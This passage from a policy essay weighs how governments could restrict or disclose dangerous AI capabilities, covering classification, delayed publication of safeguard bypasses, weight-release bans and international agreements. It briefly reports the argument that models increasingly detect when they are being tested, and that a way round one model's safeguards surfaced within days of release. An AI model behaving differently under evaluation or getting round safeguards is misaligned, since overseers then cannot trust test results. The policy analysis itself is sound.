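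A graded label of this kind would weaken the Secret label less than applying Secret to everything. The early warning is also useful. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued in 2026 that the most capable models are ones companies have not disclosed, so government testing misses them. It wants companies to report such models at any stage of development.

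But Pistillo and Stix deliberately left open what the public should learn. The credibility of the other restrictions depends on the answer, because people who develop or use open models cannot judge whether a ban on releasing weights is necessary unless they see evidence that the models are dangerous. If officials classify that evidence, the ban fails the test of visible reasons. Pistillo and Stix note that regulators who know less than companies may restrict too much or too little, and the same is true of voters.

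Separating a finding's conclusion from its details would help restrictions stay credible. An attacker learns little from a report that a model can break into corporate networks, since he could find that out by trying it. Step-by-step instructions for getting past the model's safeguards are more useful to him, but only until the developer fixes the weakness. Security researchers already commonly give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. AI companies could publish conclusions at once and hold back the instructions for a similar period.

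Secrecy would not last much longer anyway once a model is public. The government heard of a way round Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. But some findings need longer protection, such as a test whose questions would teach someone how to make a biological weapon. An independent scientist with a clearance could check such findings and publish a judgement without revealing the questions.

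### What each side has to assume

The strongest arguments for broad restrictions support different kinds of rule. AI is general-purpose, so a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and nobody can release only the defensive ability. This is a good reason to restrict all of a dangerous model's weights. Justifying restrictions on research in general also requires assuming that dangerous abilities will arrive without enough warning to stop later.

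Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop well short of the danger. Pistillo and Stix assume that testers can detect warning signs along the way, which would let governments wait for a test result and then restrict one model. Scher has since questioned this, arguing that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may mean little. Evidence on how often tests miss abilities that people later find in released models would therefore help determine how broad the rules should be.

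Supporters of broad restrictions also say that nobody can mark off the dangerous part of a field in advance. This justifies starting with a broad rule only if someone will narrow it later. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards within about two months because the safeguards were frustrating its customers. Government classifiers have no customers to lose and have rarely narrowed anything quickly, so a broad government rule needs an expiry date more than a company's rule does.

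Nobody can recall model weights or virus data after publication, which is a reason for caution before release. That reason doesn't apply to models that run only on a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours.

Opponents of broad restrictions point out that researchers can move abroad, and FAS has described how other countries have become better at attracting and keeping talent in fields such as AI. This is a strong objection to one country restricting its own researchers, but a much weaker one to an agreement that covers every country with serious AI research. Scher and colleagues expect that even an agreement between the United States and China would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

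The argument from independent discovery depends on a delay being worth little. If rivals will match a model in six months anyway, secrecy provides only a six-month delay. That could be very valuable if people use it to repair software or develop a vaccine, and almost worthless if nobody uses it. A government that asks researchers to keep a secret should therefore say how it will use the time before the secret gets out.

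Opponents also argue that outsiders must be able to check safety claims. They have to assume that outsiders will do so and have enough access to do it well. The public record so far supports the opponents, since outsiders' work on GPT-2 and Mythos Preview helped show which warnings were justified.

The number of people whose cooperation matters may soon fall. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor those systems more closely than people, with fewer moral and legal objections. But a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so there would be fewer human researchers to report it.
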